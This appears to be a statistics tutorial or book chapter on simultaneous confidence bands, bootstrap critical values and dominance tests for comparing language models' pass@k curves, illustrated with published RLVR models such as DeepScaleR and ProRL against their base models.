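A Bonferroni correction adds little width to the intervals when an evaluator names two or three budgets in advance. In the example with three kinds of task, the exact multiple for k = 1 and k = 128 together is 2.17, so Bonferroni's 2.24 makes the intervals only 3% wider than necessary. With three budgets, the corrected intervals are at most 22% wider than pointwise ones, however the errors are related.

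A Bonferroni correction over ten budgets spread across the range can also be a reasonable compromise if the evaluator fixes the budgets beforehand. For a single model, true pass@k never falls as k rises, so limits at ten budgets also constrain the curve between them. This doesn't carry over directly to a difference curve, which can rise or fall between two chosen budgets.

Another advantage of Bonferroni is that it needs only the standard error at each budget, so a reader can apply it to a published plot without the results on individual items. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, for example, reported that RL-REPLACE led the fully trained model by 6.10 points at k = 256, with an interval from 0.82 to 11.02. Widening this interval in proportion would put its lower limit at about 0.1 for two budgets and about −0.3 for three. The lead is therefore convincing only if k = 256 was one of at most two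 budgets of interest.

For the same reason, Bonferroni is less exposed to errors in estimated correlations. Hassler and colleagues recommend it when variances and correlations are both hard to estimate. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, reach a similar conclusion about comparing forecasting methods over many horizons and variables. In their simulations with independent observations, the sup-t and Bonferroni bands both had coverage very close to the target. When successive observations were strongly dependent, the standard errors were too small and the sup-t bands covered too little. The extra width of the Bonferroni bands made up for part of the shortfall. That width is a useful safety margin, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, because the Bonferroni proof assumes that each separate interval has its intended error rate.

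This assumption is harder to meet when there are many budgets. With 128, each interval needs 99.96% coverage, which depends on the extreme tails of the error distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable. Estimating the limits directly from bootstrap percentiles is no easier, since on average fewer than one of 4,000 redraws would fall beyond each limit. An evaluator who has the results on every item can avoid the problem by using the sup-t band, because the data that provide the standard errors also contain the correlations it needs.

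## How is a simultaneous bootstrap band computed?

A sup-t band uses a multiple of the standard error called the critical value, which the bootstrap finds by simulation. The method works for any curve that is an average of per-item curves, such as one model's pass@k, the difference curve D(k), or a success rate plotted against a token limit.

### The algorithm

Let y_i(k) be the result of item i at budget k, for example its estimated pass@k or the difference in estimated pass@k between two models. Yang uses a multiplier bootstrap, which simulates sampling error by giving each item's deviation from the mean a random weight. With m items, the steps are:

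1. At every budget, average the y_i(k) over the items to get the estimated curve ȳ(k).
2. At every budget, calculate the standard deviation s(k) of the item results and the standard error s(k)/√m.
3. Draw one random multiplier g_i for each item from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The item keeps this multiplier at every budget.
4. At every budget, calculate the simulated error, which is the average over items of g_i × (y_i(k) − ȳ(k)). Divide it by the standard error, and record the largest absolute value along the curve.
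5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times with new multipliers. The critical value c is the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
6. Draw the band from ȳ(k) − c × s(k)/√m to ȳ(k) + c × s(k)/√m at every budget.

Each draw needs only one recorded number because the possible bands are nested, as Buja and Rolke explain. If the band uses the same multiple of the standard error at every budget, raising that multiple widens the band everywhere, so each simulated error curve has a smallest band that contains it. The multiple for that band is the curve's largest standardised deviation. Using the 95th percentile of these deviations as the multiple therefore gives a band that contains 95% of the simulated curves. Choosing the upper and lower limits separately at 128 budgets would mean searching over 256 numbers.

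With 1,060 items, 128 budgets and 4,000 draws, the calculation takes about 540 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in seconds. It requires no new model attempts.

### One draw by hand

Suppose that step 3 gives the six items in the earlier example the multipliers 1, −1, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0. At k = 1, the items' differences deviate from their mean of 0.25 by +0.25, +0.25, 0, +0.25, −0.50 and −0.25. Multiplying each deviation by its item's multiplier and adding up gives

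0.25 − 0.25 + 0 − 0.125 − 0.75 + 0 = −0.875.

Dividing by six gives a simulated error of −0.146, which is −1.13 standard errors. The same multipliers give the errors at the other budgets:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated difference D(k) | +0.250 | +0.083 | −0.083 | −0.167 |
| Standard error | 0.129 | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| D(k) in standard errors | 1.94 | 0.62 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
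| Simulated error | −0.146 | −0.174 | −0.188 | −0.208 |
| Simulated error in standard errors | −1.13 | −1.29 | −1.34 | −1.25 |

The largest absolute value in the last row is 1.34, at k = 3, so this draw adds 1.34 to the list in step 5.

The third row of the table is enough to judge the visible crossing. The band supports a crossing only if it lies entirely above zero at a small budget and entirely below zero at a larger one. Model A leads by 1.94 standard errors at k = 1 and trails by 1.00 at k = 4. In large samples, a critical value for four budgets lies between 1.96 (pointwise) and 2.50 (Bonferroni). Both figures are below 1.96, so the band would include zero at both budgets, and the data support neither the early lead nor the late deficit.

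As before, six items serve only to show the arithmetic.

### Why an item keeps its multiplier at every budget

Item 5 has the largest multiplier in the draw above, and model A does worse than its average on that item at every budget. The item therefore pulls the simulated error down along the whole curve. The same would happen in a real study if the benchmark included, by chance, too many items like item 5.

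The algebra shows that the simulated errors have the right correlations. Multipliers for different items are independent, so products of two different multipliers average to zero, while the square of each multiplier averages to one. Over many draws, the covariance between the simulated errors at budgets j and k is therefore

(1/m²) × the sum over items of (y_i(j) − ȳ(j)) × (y_i(k) − ȳ(k)).

This is the usual estimate of the covariance between the real errors, apart from a factor of (m − 1)/m. If each budget had its own set of multipliers, the simulated errors at different budgets would be independent. The critical value for 128 budgets would then be about 3.54, compared with 3.55 for Bonferroni, so the bootstrap band would be almost as wide as a Bonferroni band.

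Yang tested whether the method adapts to different correlations by simulating studies with 400 items and six budgets. The errors were equally correlated in one set of simulations, partly opposed in another and independent in a third. A one-sided version of the method, which tests for a loss at any budget, had false alarm rates of 4.5%, 4.9% and 5.1%, close to the intended 5%.

### Redrawing whole items

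The bootstrap introduced earlier, which redraws whole items, is closely related to the multiplier version. If a redraw includes item i a total of N_i times, the redrawn average minus the original average equals

(1/m) × the sum over items of (N_i − 1) × (y_i(k) − ȳ(k)).

Redrawing is therefore equivalent to using N_i − 1 as the multiplier for item i. The earlier redraw of items 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6 corresponds to the multipliers 1, −1, 0, 0, −1 and 1. Across redraws, each multiplier has mean 0 and variance 1 − 1/m, so the two methods give nearly the same band when there are many items.

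The two methods differ more when few items determine the result. An evaluator who redraws items may also recalculate the standard error each time, which imitates the real study more fully. But in the six-item example, a third of redraws leave out item 5. All the differences at k = 4 are then zero, so the recalculated standard error is also zero and the standardised deviation is undefined. The multiplier bootstrap avoids this by keeping the original standard errors. However, it produces a number even when one item determines the whole result, so the evaluator has to check how many items contribute at each budget.

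Redrawing is more flexible because it also works for curves that are not averages of per-item curves. In *Functional Regression with Interacting Latent Mean and Variance Processes*, Chou and Chiou (2026) predict an outcome from both the level and the variability of a measured curve. Estimating their coefficient curves takes several stages of smoothing and fitting, so they redraw subjects, keeping each subject's measurements together, and repeat every stage. The bands had satisfactory coverage in their simulations. However, their setting is much harder than a plain average over items, and they describe a proof that the method works there as an open problem.

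### What the guarantee requires

Yang proves that the band's coverage approaches 95% as the number of items grows. By the central limit theorem, averages over many independent items have errors that are roughly jointly normal across the budgets, even if the item results are not normal. The multipliers simulate normal errors with the sample's correlations, which approach the true correlations as items are added. The largest simulated deviation then has nearly the same distribution as the largest real one, so its 95th percentile is the right multiple.

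The proof assumes that items are drawn independently from a population of tasks, but items adapted from the same source may not be independent. It also assumes that the largest budget K stays fixed as the number of items grows, and that the results vary across items at every budget. The last assumption fails if two models have solved exactly the same items by k = 100. Every difference at that budget is then zero, so the standard error is also zero and the band shrinks to a single point, even though the true difference may not be zero.

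The number of attempts per item can stay small, provided it is at least K, because each item's result already includes the randomness of its attempts. The errors at neighbouring budgets can also be almost perfectly correlated. This would cause problems for methods that invert the correlation matrix, but the bootstrap doesn't invert it.

The guarantee applies to the task-population target. For the fixed-benchmark target, the band is wider than necessary because the variation across items includes real differences between items as well as attempt noise.

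### Coverage in simulations

A proof about large samples does not show whether 1,000 items are enough, so Yang simulated studies in which the true curve was known. For each of several pairs of models, Yang started with a joint distribution of the two models' success probabilities, fitted to real results, then drew items and attempts from it and computed a band over every budget from 1 to n, the number of attempts per item. The studies had either 1,060 items with 128 attempts each or 1,000 items with 256.

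The 95% band contained the entire true curve in 94.4% to 95.2% of simulated studies. With 2,000 studies per design, each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so all are consistent with 95%. This is reassuring because the budgets included k = n, the most difficult one for the normal approximation. At that budget, each item's difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a late loss may depend on a few percent of the items. The upper limit at k = n, on its own, held in 99.4% to 99.8% of studies. A limit about 2.55 standard errors above the estimate, as in Yang's analysis of real data, should hold in about 99.5%.

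The one-sided test for a loss gives some evidence about other benchmark sizes, with a false alarm rate between 5.0% and 5.8% for benchmarks of 250 to 8,000 items. All these simulations drew the items independently, so they check the calculation but not whether the items in a real benchmark are independent.

### Small samples

Bootstrap bands can be too narrow when there are few items. Liebl and Reimherr (2019), in *Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters*, tested a bootstrap band on simulated samples of random curves with a known average. They computed the band by drawing error curves from a normal distribution with covariances estimated from the sample. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the band excluded the true average in 9.0% to 12.4% of samples of 15 curves, depending on how rough the curves were. With 100 curves, the rate was 5.6% to 6.0%.

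This applies to the algorithm above because a weighted sum of normal multipliers is normal, so the multiplier bootstrap also draws error curves from a normal distribution with estimated covariances. Both methods treat the estimated standard errors as exact. In a small sample, a standard error is sometimes much too small by chance, and the real deviation then equals many estimated standard errors. The simulated deviations don't include this variation, so the critical value is too low. The factor of (m − 1)/m narrows the multiplier band further, by about 3% with 15 items and 0.5% with 100.

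The alternative that Liebl and Reimherr propose replaces the simulation with a formula. If a smooth error curve exceeds a threshold anywhere, it either starts above the threshold or crosses it upwards at some point. The chance of exceeding the threshold is therefore at most the chance of starting above it plus the expected number of upward crossings. For a band with a constant multiple c and normal errors, the Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of crossings, and c solves

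P(Z > c) + (L/2π) × exp(−c²/2) = 0.025,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The right-hand side is half of 5% because the curve can leave the band on either side. L measures the total roughness of the standardised error curve. It is the standard deviation of the curve's slope, added up over the whole range of budgets.

The earlier example with three equally common kinds of task provides a test. There L is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is the correlation between the errors at the two ends of the curve. That correlation is 0.73, so L is about 0.75 and the formula gives c = 2.19, the same value as before. (With more than three kinds of task, L can be larger than this angle.)

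For small samples, Liebl and Reimherr use a version based on the t distribution to account for error in the estimated standard errors. In the same example, this version raises the critical value to about 2.42 for 15 items and 2.22 for 100 items. Their t-based bands had false alarm rates of 3.0% to 5.2% in the simulations, including those with only 15 curves.

The t correction is less certain to work for pass@k. It assumes that the individual curves are normally distributed, as they were in those simulations. At large budgets, most items' differences are zero and a few are close to −1 or 1. A sample of 15 such items may contain none of the rare ones that decide the comparison, and adjusting the critical value cannot correct for their absence.

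Buja and Rolke quote a broader objection from C. Loader, who in 2001 called bootstrap methods "extremely unreliable" for simultaneous bands in regression because they depend on the far tails of the error distribution, which the bootstrap models badly. Buja and Rolke reply that the simulation shows how far into the tails a band reaches. In Yang's DeepScaleR comparison on 1,060 problems, the critical value of about 2.55 corresponds to a 98.9% pointwise interval, far less extreme than the 99.96% interval required by Bonferroni for 128 budgets. Buja and Rolke concede that regression bands also suffer from bias, because smoothing distorts the estimated curve. The unbiased pass@k estimator avoids that problem for budgets up to n.

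### Which budgets to include

Using a dense grid of budgets barely widens the band, since the critical value in the DeepScaleR comparison was about the same for all 128 budgets as for ten. A dense grid also locates changes more precisely. It showed DeepScaleR above its base model at every budget up to 10 and below it from 61 onwards, compared with 8 and 64 on the sparse grid.

The critical value depends more on the range of budgets than on their spacing. In the example with three kinds of task, it is about 2.00 if the curve stops at k = 16, 2.12 if it stops at 64 and 2.19 if it stops at 128. An evaluator should choose the largest budget before seeing the results. Shortening the range afterwards to make the band narrower, or to leave out an awkward part of the curve, invalidates the stated coverage.

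### The shape of the band

A sup-t band is wider where the standard error is larger. In the DeepScaleR comparison, the band extended 1.0 percentage point on either side of the estimate at k = 1, 0.9 points at k = 8 and 1.6 points at k = 128.

Chou and Chiou instead use a band of constant width. They record the largest deviation without dividing by the standard error, so the noisiest part of the curve can determine the width everywhere. For DeepScaleR, such a band would have to extend at least 1.24 points either side of the estimate to give 95% coverage at k = 128 alone. It would not establish the lead of 1.04 points at k = 10, which the sup-t band does, though it could be narrower than the sup-t band at k = 128. A constant width makes sense if an error of one point matters equally at every budget, but a sup-t band is usually the better default because it is narrower where the estimate is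 more precise.

Liebl and Reimherr also let the multiple itself vary. They point out that a constant multiple makes the band wider than necessary where neighbouring errors are strongly correlated and too narrow where they are weakly correlated. Their "fair" band spreads the risk of upward crossings evenly over the range, so each half of the range gets half the risk. An evaluator can then read the band over part of the range and know the error rate for that part.

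When the budget is a number of attempts, where a fair band is wider depends on how the range is split in half. Between 1 and 128 attempts, the midpoint is about 64 on a linear axis and 11 on a logarithmic one. In the example with three kinds of task, 62% of the total roughness lies below k = 64 but only 9% lies below k = 11. A fair band would therefore be relatively wide at small budgets on a linear axis and at large budgets on a logarithmic one. The critical value of a sup-t band is the same on either axis.

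### Limits at 0 and 1

A band for one model's pass@k can extend below 0 or above 1. In the six-item example, model B's pass@4 is 0.833 with a standard error of 0.167, so even a pointwise interval reaches 1.16. The evaluator can cut the band off at 1 without changing its coverage, because the true curve never exceeds 1.

Because the true curve never falls as k rises, the evaluator can also raise each lower limit to the highest lower limit at any smaller budget, and reduce each upper limit to the lowest upper limit at any larger budget. If the original band contains the true curve, so does the adjusted band. For a difference curve, the evaluator can cut the band off at −1 and 1 but cannot tighten the band this way.

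Cutting off the band does not help when a model solves no items. The estimate and standard error are then both zero, so the band has no width, even though the model might well solve some items in another sample.

### How many draws

The critical value is a percentile of simulated numbers, so it varies slightly between runs. With 4,000 draws, the share of the bootstrap distribution that falls inside the band has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. For a critical value near 2.55, this corresponds to a standard error of about 0.03 in the critical value, or about 1% of the band's width. Yang repeated the DeepScaleR analysis with 20 different random seeds, and the band supported a crossover every time.

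Finer details, such as the first budget with an established loss, can depend on the random seed. That budget was k = 61, where the upper limit was only 0.01 percentage points below zero, so a band 1% wider would have included zero. Using 10,000 or more draws reduces this noise with little extra computation. Buja and Rolke suggest 9,999, so that the 9,500th value in ascending order marks the 95% point. More draws do not reduce the uncertainty from having too few items.

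### A band without simulation

For a single model, another method gives a band without a bootstrap or a standard error. Suppose a model attempts an item repeatedly, and let T be the number of the first successful attempt. T is at most k exactly when at least one of the first k attempts succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an item drawn at random from the task population, the probability that T is at most k is the average of this probability over that population, which is pass@k. The pass@k curve is therefore the cumulative distribution function of T.

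An evaluator can estimate this function by recording the attempt on which each item is first solved. The estimate at budget k is the share of items solved by attempt k. Items still unsolved after n attempts count as unsolved at every budget up to n.

Statisticians have a classic result for such estimates. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a first version in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. For m independent items, the probability that the estimated curve is more than ε away from the true one at any budget is at most

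2 × exp(−2mε²).

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the half-width of a 95% band:

ε = √(log(2/0.05) / (2m)) ≈ 1.36/√m,

where log is the natural logarithm. The band extends 13.6 percentage points either side of the estimate for 100 items and 4.2 points for 1,060. It holds at every budget at once and for any number of items, including small benchmarks for which the bootstrap is unreliable. It also keeps its width when the model solves nothing.

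The drawback of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) band is that it is wide, especially where pass@k is near 0 or 1. With 200 items from the example with three kinds of task, and enough attempts to make attempt noise negligible, the sup-t band extends 2.2 points either side of the estimate at k = 1 and 6.3 points at k = 64. The DKW band extends 9.6 points at both. It also ignores all attempts after the first success, while Chen and colleagues' estimator uses all n attempts. The DKW guarantee applies to the curve of first successes and does not automatically carry over to their estimator.

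The formula also gives a quick check on bootstrap code. The results for one model lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot be much more than 0.5. A sup-t band with a critical value below about 2.7 should therefore never extend noticeably more than 1.36/√m either side of the estimate. If it does, the code probably contains a mistake, such as using the standard deviation instead of the standard error.

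The simplest way to extend the method to two models is to build a 97.5% band for each and combine the limits. With 1,060 items, this band for the difference extends 9.1 points on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 points for Yang's sup-t band at the budgets above. The combined band is far too wide to detect a difference of one or two points because it does not account for both models attempting the same items.

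## How can two models be compared over their whole curves?

When two models attempt the same items, a benchmark with too many easy items raises both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared error. At any budget,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same items. A band around the difference curve D(k) includes this covariance, which two separate bands leave out.

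### Why separate bands mislead

In the six-item example at k = 1, the standard error is 0.190 for model A and 0.083 for model B. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.190² + 0.083²) = 0.207. The standard error computed from the per-item differences is only 0.129, so model A's lead of 0.25 is 1.9 standard errors instead of 1.2.

If both models' results vary equally across items, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between those results. In a worked example by Miller, the variance falls by one third. Wang recommends paired comparisons generally, since they need no extra attempts.

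The saving can be much larger at large budgets. In Yang's comparison of DeepScaleR with its base model on 1,060 competition problems, the base alone solved 33 items within 128 attempts and DeepScaleR alone solved 12. The gap is 21 items, or 2.0 percentage points, which is more than three times its standard error of 0.63 points. If the two models had solved 85% and 83% of the items and each score were plotted separately, each would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Even pointwise 95% intervals would then overlap, because the gap would have to exceed 4.4 points to separate them.

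Bands computed separately for each model can still show that one model leads at budgets where the bands do not overlap. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, prove that if both bands contain their curves and one model's lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit at some budget, the first model is ahead there. The chance that at least one band misses part of its curve is at most the sum of the two bands' error rates. Overlapping bands, however, are not evidence that the models are equal.

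Pairing doesn't help when the target is the fixed benchmark. The only error then comes from the attempts, which are independent between models, so the covariance is zero. Separate bands also suit curves from separate random searches. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, construct them for tuning curves, which plot a method's performance against the number of hyperparameter choices (training settings) tried. Each method's choices are drawn separately at random, so there are no matched pairs to subtract.

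### Testing for a loss at any budget

Yang's dominance test looks for evidence that a model is behind at any budget up to K. The null hypothesis is that D(k), here the trained model minus its base, is zero or more at every budget. The test has three steps:

1. Divide the estimated difference by its standard error at every budget, and take the lowest value.
2. Simulate error curves with the multiplier bootstrap, as for a band, but record the lowest standardised value of each curve instead of the largest absolute value.
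3. Reject the hypothesis if the observed minimum is below the 5th percentile of the simulated minima.

In the six-item example, the standardised differences are 1.94, 0.62, −0.60 and −1.00, so the observed minimum is −1.00. The draw worked out by hand earlier had a lower minimum, −1.34. In large samples the 5th percentile is at most −1.645, the value for a single budget. The observed minimum is above that, so the test finds no evidence that model A is ever behind.

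The simulation assumes that the two true curves are identical, although the hypothesis also allows the trained model to be ahead. A true lead at some budget raises the standardised difference there, which cannot lower the minimum. A test with a 5% false alarm rate for identical curves therefore has a rate of at most 5% whenever the hypothesis holds.

A rejection shows that the model is worse at some budget, but not that the two curves cross, because the test also rejects when the model is worse at every budget.

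### Supporting a crossover and locating it

Yang's criterion for a crossover, applied earlier to the six-item example, is that the two-sided sup-t band on D(k) lies entirely above zero at some budget j and entirely below zero at a larger budget l. If the band contains the true curve, D(j) is positive and D(l) is negative, so the curve changes sign at least once between j and l. This holds even if the evaluator picks j and l after seeing the plot.

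The same band gives an interval for the first budget at which the trained model falls behind. The interval starts at the first budget where the band is not entirely above zero and ends at the first budget where it is entirely below zero. For DeepScaleR on the 1,060 problems, the band is entirely above zero up to k = 10 and first entirely below zero at k = 61, so the interval is 11 to 61. The estimated curve turns negative at k = 22, but reporting that number alone would suggest far more precision than the data provide.

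If the band is never below zero, the interval has no upper end. An interval from 14 to infinity means the data rule out a loss before k = 14 but are consistent with no loss at any budget. Unbounded intervals are unavoidable when two curves run close together, because a small vertical error can move the crossing a long way or remove it. When Yang simulated a model with no true crossover, standard intervals of the form "estimate plus or minus a margin", which are always finite, never contained the right answer, infinity.

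Yang distinguishes three grades of evidence. A visible crossing, where the estimated curve changes sign, may be noise. A rejection by the dominance test establishes a loss, and a supported crossover establishes both an early gain and a later loss.

The last two grades are closer than they seem, because two tests together can establish a crossover that the two-sided band narrowly misses. The evaluator decides in advance to announce a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead at k = 1 and the dominance test also rejects. If there is no such crossover, either the model is not ahead at k = 1 or it never falls behind. In each case, a false announcement requires a false rejection by one particular test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Unlike the band, however, the two tests do not show at which values of k the model falls behind.

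### Nine published models

Yang applied these methods to nine public RLVR-trained models, comparing each with its base model. The benchmark had 1,000 mathematics items, and each model made 128 or 256 attempts per item, with response limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Five of the models came from the SimpleRL-Zoo family, and Yue and colleagues had used four of these as evidence that RLVR adds no new abilities. The table also includes four comparisons on the 1,060 competition problems, discussed below.

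| Trained model | Visible crossing at k | p-value of dominance test | First loss between |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 items, 3,000–16,000 tokens** | | | |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 27 | 0.029 | 14 and ∞ |
| ProRL 1.5B | 56 | 0.20 | 24 and ∞ |
| LUFFY 1.5B | none | above 0.99 | 109 and ∞ |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | none | above 0.99 | 129 and ∞ |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B | none | above 0.99 | 129 and ∞ |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | 25 | 0.017 | 13 and 114 |
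| SimpleRL-Zoo 14B | 34 | 0.15 | 14 and ∞ |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | 34 | 0.050 | 16 and ∞ |
| SimpleRL-Zoo Llama 8B | 74 | 0.41 | 30 and ∞ |
| **1,060 items, 32,000 tokens** | | | |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 22 | 0.0027 | 11 and 61 |
| ProRL 1.5B | 25 | 0.0022 | 12 and 63 |
| AceReason 7B | none | above 0.99 | 34 and ∞ |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 15 | 0.66 | 6 and ∞ |

(1.5B means 1.5 billion parameters. The p-value is the probability of a minimum at least as low as the observed one if the true curves were identical.)

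Six of the nine curves visibly cross zero, but only SimpleRL-Zoo 7B meets the band criterion, and it does so narrowly. The upper limit of its band falls below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.1 percentage points. The two procedures give different results for DeepScaleR. Its dominance test rejects at the 5% level, but its band still reaches 0.3 points above zero at k = 256. Under the two-test rule described above, it would count as a second crossover.

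Neither result is significant after correcting for the testing of several models. Yang uses Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni that compares the smallest of J p-values with 5%/J, the next smallest with 5%/(J − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had studied form one family, with a first threshold of 0.0125. The 7B model's p-value of 0.017 is above it. The other five models form a second family, with a first threshold of 0.01, and DeepScaleR's p-value is above that.

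At the other extreme, Open-Reasoner-Zero and the smallest SimpleRL-Zoo model have bands above zero at all 128 budgets, so the data show a lead throughout the measured range. But their shared base model failed to finish 78% of its responses, which makes this a weak comparison of mathematical ability.

### A supported crossover on 1,060 competition problems

Yang then assembled a benchmark that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, and fixed the analysis plan before collecting any responses. Most of the 1,060 items are olympiad problems from OlympiadBench or English versions of Chinese university entrance questions. Each model made 128 attempts per item. Responses could run to about 32,000 tokens because tighter limits can change the result of the comparison, as a later section explains.

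The curves of both 1.5B models crossed their base model's curve. DeepScaleR led by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.0 at k = 128, while ProRL led by 11.4 points and trailed by 2.1 at the same two values of k. Neither 7B model showed a statistically supported loss to its base. AceReason's estimated difference from its base stayed positive throughout and ended at 0.8 points, though its lead is established only up to k = 33. Skywork-OR1 began 3.7 points ahead of its base and finished level with it.

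The two crossovers are much more secure than the earlier results. Their p-values would pass Holm's procedure even if all 13 comparisons in the table were treated as one family, which would make the first two thresholds 0.0038 and 0.0042. Yang applies this correction to the dominance tests but leaves each band at 95%. A stricter analysis would also widen the bands. If the error rate were split equally across the four models, the Kac–Rice formula would give a critical value of about 3.03 for DeepScaleR. Its deficit at k = 128 is 3.1 standard errors, so its crossover would narrowly remain significant. ProRL's deficit is slightly larger, at 3.3 standard errors.

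### The few items behind the late loss

When k equals n, the number of attempts made, an item's estimated pass@k is 1 if the model ever solved it and 0 otherwise. The estimated difference is then simply

(items only the trained model solved − items only the base solved) / m.

For DeepScaleR this is (12 − 33)/1,060, and for ProRL it is (11 − 33)/1,060. The entire late loss comes from about 3% of the items, and the share is 2% to 3% for most of the other models Yang examined this way.

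Because this result depends on so few items, it needs a check that doesn't use the normal approximation. If each of the 45 items on which DeepScaleR and its base differ were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 12 would occur about once in 400 studies. The loss at k = 128 is therefore hard to dismiss as chance. It is also small enough that the band at k = 128 would have reached zero if DeepScaleR had solved about five of the 33 items it missed once each.

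Yang emphasises that removing the 33 items eliminates the crossover. At k = 128 this is bound to happen, because the base can't be ahead on any item after every item that only it solved is removed. A more informative test is to remove the 33 items that the base solved least often, regardless of how the trained model did on them. ProRL's crossover is then still supported, with a first loss between k = 10 and k = 58. DeepScaleR's deficit shrinks to 0.3 points and its crossover is no longer supported, so the evidence for it depends partly on the hardest items the base can solve.

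The failures seem to be real wrong answers. On DeepScaleR's 33 items, over 99% of responses ended with a properly formatted answer, and a more lenient scorer found no correct answers that the original scorer had missed. On the typical item, about half of the responses gave the same wrong answer.

### Single-number summaries

One alternative to a band is the area under the curve, which amounts to the curve's average height. Comparing areas can hide a crossing, as the six-item example showed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) defines AUC@k as the average of pass@1 through pass@k, which weights every budget equally. *The Geometric Reasoner* (2026) instead measures the area on a logarithmic axis, so going from 1 attempt to 2 counts as much as going from 64 to 128.

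This choice reverses the ranking of DeepScaleR and its base on the 1,060 problems. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 128, DeepScaleR is ahead by an average of 1.6 points. If every budget counts equally, it is behind by about 0.8 points, because 107 of the 128 budgets lie beyond the point where the curves visibly cross.

To calculate the standard error of such an area, the evaluator averages each item's paired differences over the chosen budgets, then treats that average as an ordinary score for the item.

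Another option is to report the difference between the models at one budget. Zhou uses the difference in pass@256, but warns that it is useful only together with pass@1. Comparing the models at two budgets fixed in advance can establish, without a simultaneous band, that their curves cross, but it can't show where they cross or which model is ahead between those budgets.

An evaluator can also use the curve to estimate how many attempts a model needs to reach a target success rate. Because a single model's true pass@k never falls as k rises, its band gives an interval for this number. The interval runs from the first budget where the upper limit reaches the target to the first budget where the lower limit does.

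Such intervals can be very wide where the curve is flat. In the earlier benchmark of 200 items, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0 in equal proportions, the model needs 69 attempts to reach 50%. The band extends only about 6.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, but it gives an interval from 37 to about 118 attempts. For a target of 70%, the interval has no upper end because a third of the items are impossible. If a difference in required attempts matters to a decision, the evaluator should report both models' intervals and not just the ratio of the two estimates.

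### Ahead at every budget, but less reliable

Even an established lead at every budget doesn't make a model better for every purpose. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) recommends a different curve, Cover@τ, which is the share of items that a model solves with probability at least τ in a single attempt. Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

At k = 1, all values of τ have equal weight. At k = 128, half of the weight falls on values below 0.0054, so pass@128 mostly measures whether a model can solve an item at all.

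Suppose model A solves each item with probability 0.5, while model B solves a fifth of the items with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.2. Model A has the higher pass@k at every budget. But if a user needs each attempt to have a 90% chance of success, only model B is reliable enough, and only on a fifth of the items.

The same integral limits how often two pass@k curves can cross. Yang proves that D(k) changes sign no more often than the difference between the two models' Cover@τ curves does. If one model has more items above every reliability threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k.

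### Equal cost instead of equal attempts

Comparing models at the same k treats an attempt by a large model and an attempt by a small one as equally expensive. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, instead gave each model as many attempts as a fixed amount of computation or time allowed. If one attempt costs a for model A and b for model B, the difference at a total cost of C per item is

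pass@⌊C/a⌋ for A − pass@⌊C/b⌋ for B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number of attempts.

In the six-item example, model A leads at k = 1 and k = 2, but this lead disappears at equal cost if an attempt by A costs twice as much as one by model B. For the price of one attempt by A, model B makes two, and both models score 0.583. For the price of two attempts by A, model B makes four and leads by 0.833 to 0.667.

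Hassid and colleagues compared versions of Code Llama, a code-writing model, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. One attempt by the largest used 10.4 times as much computation as one by the smallest and took 14.2 times as long. Given the same number of attempts, the larger models solved more problems. Given the same computation or time, the 7B and 13B versions beat the 34B and 70B versions at every budget on two benchmarks of short programming problems. On harder problems, the 7B version was competitive only at small budgets. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) also found that whether an 8B or a 70B version of Llama 3 did better depended on the budget and the task. On competitive programming, the 70B version almost always solved more problems on the same budget.

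These comparisons depend on an automatic test that can pick out a correct answer. When Hassid and colleagues had language models rank the small model's outputs instead, the chosen output was worse than a single output from a larger model.

To build a bootstrap band for the difference between two models, the evaluator uses the formula above to calculate the difference for every item at each budget C in a grid, then runs the usual algorithm on those differences. The items remain paired even though the numbers of attempts differ. The model that uses less of the budget per attempt needs more attempts per item, which is why Hassid and colleagues collected 2,000 from the smallest model and 200 from the largest on two of their benchmarks.

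The compute used per attempt is often an estimate. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of formal algebra proofs, approximates a model's total compute as its size times its average output length times the number of attempts. Average length depends on which items are in the benchmark. To include that uncertainty, an evaluator should redraw whole items and recalculate the average each time.

Cost is also not proportional to k if the system stops after its first success, as in the cost comparison in *Seq@K* (2026). An item with success probability p then uses an average of

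(1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

attempts. With a limit of ten, this is about 2.0 attempts if p = 0.5 and 9.6 if p = 0.01. A reliable model therefore spends much less than its limit, and comparing models at equal limits understates its advantage. On a plot of success against average spending, both coordinates are uncertain, so the bootstrap has to redraw each item's cost and result together.

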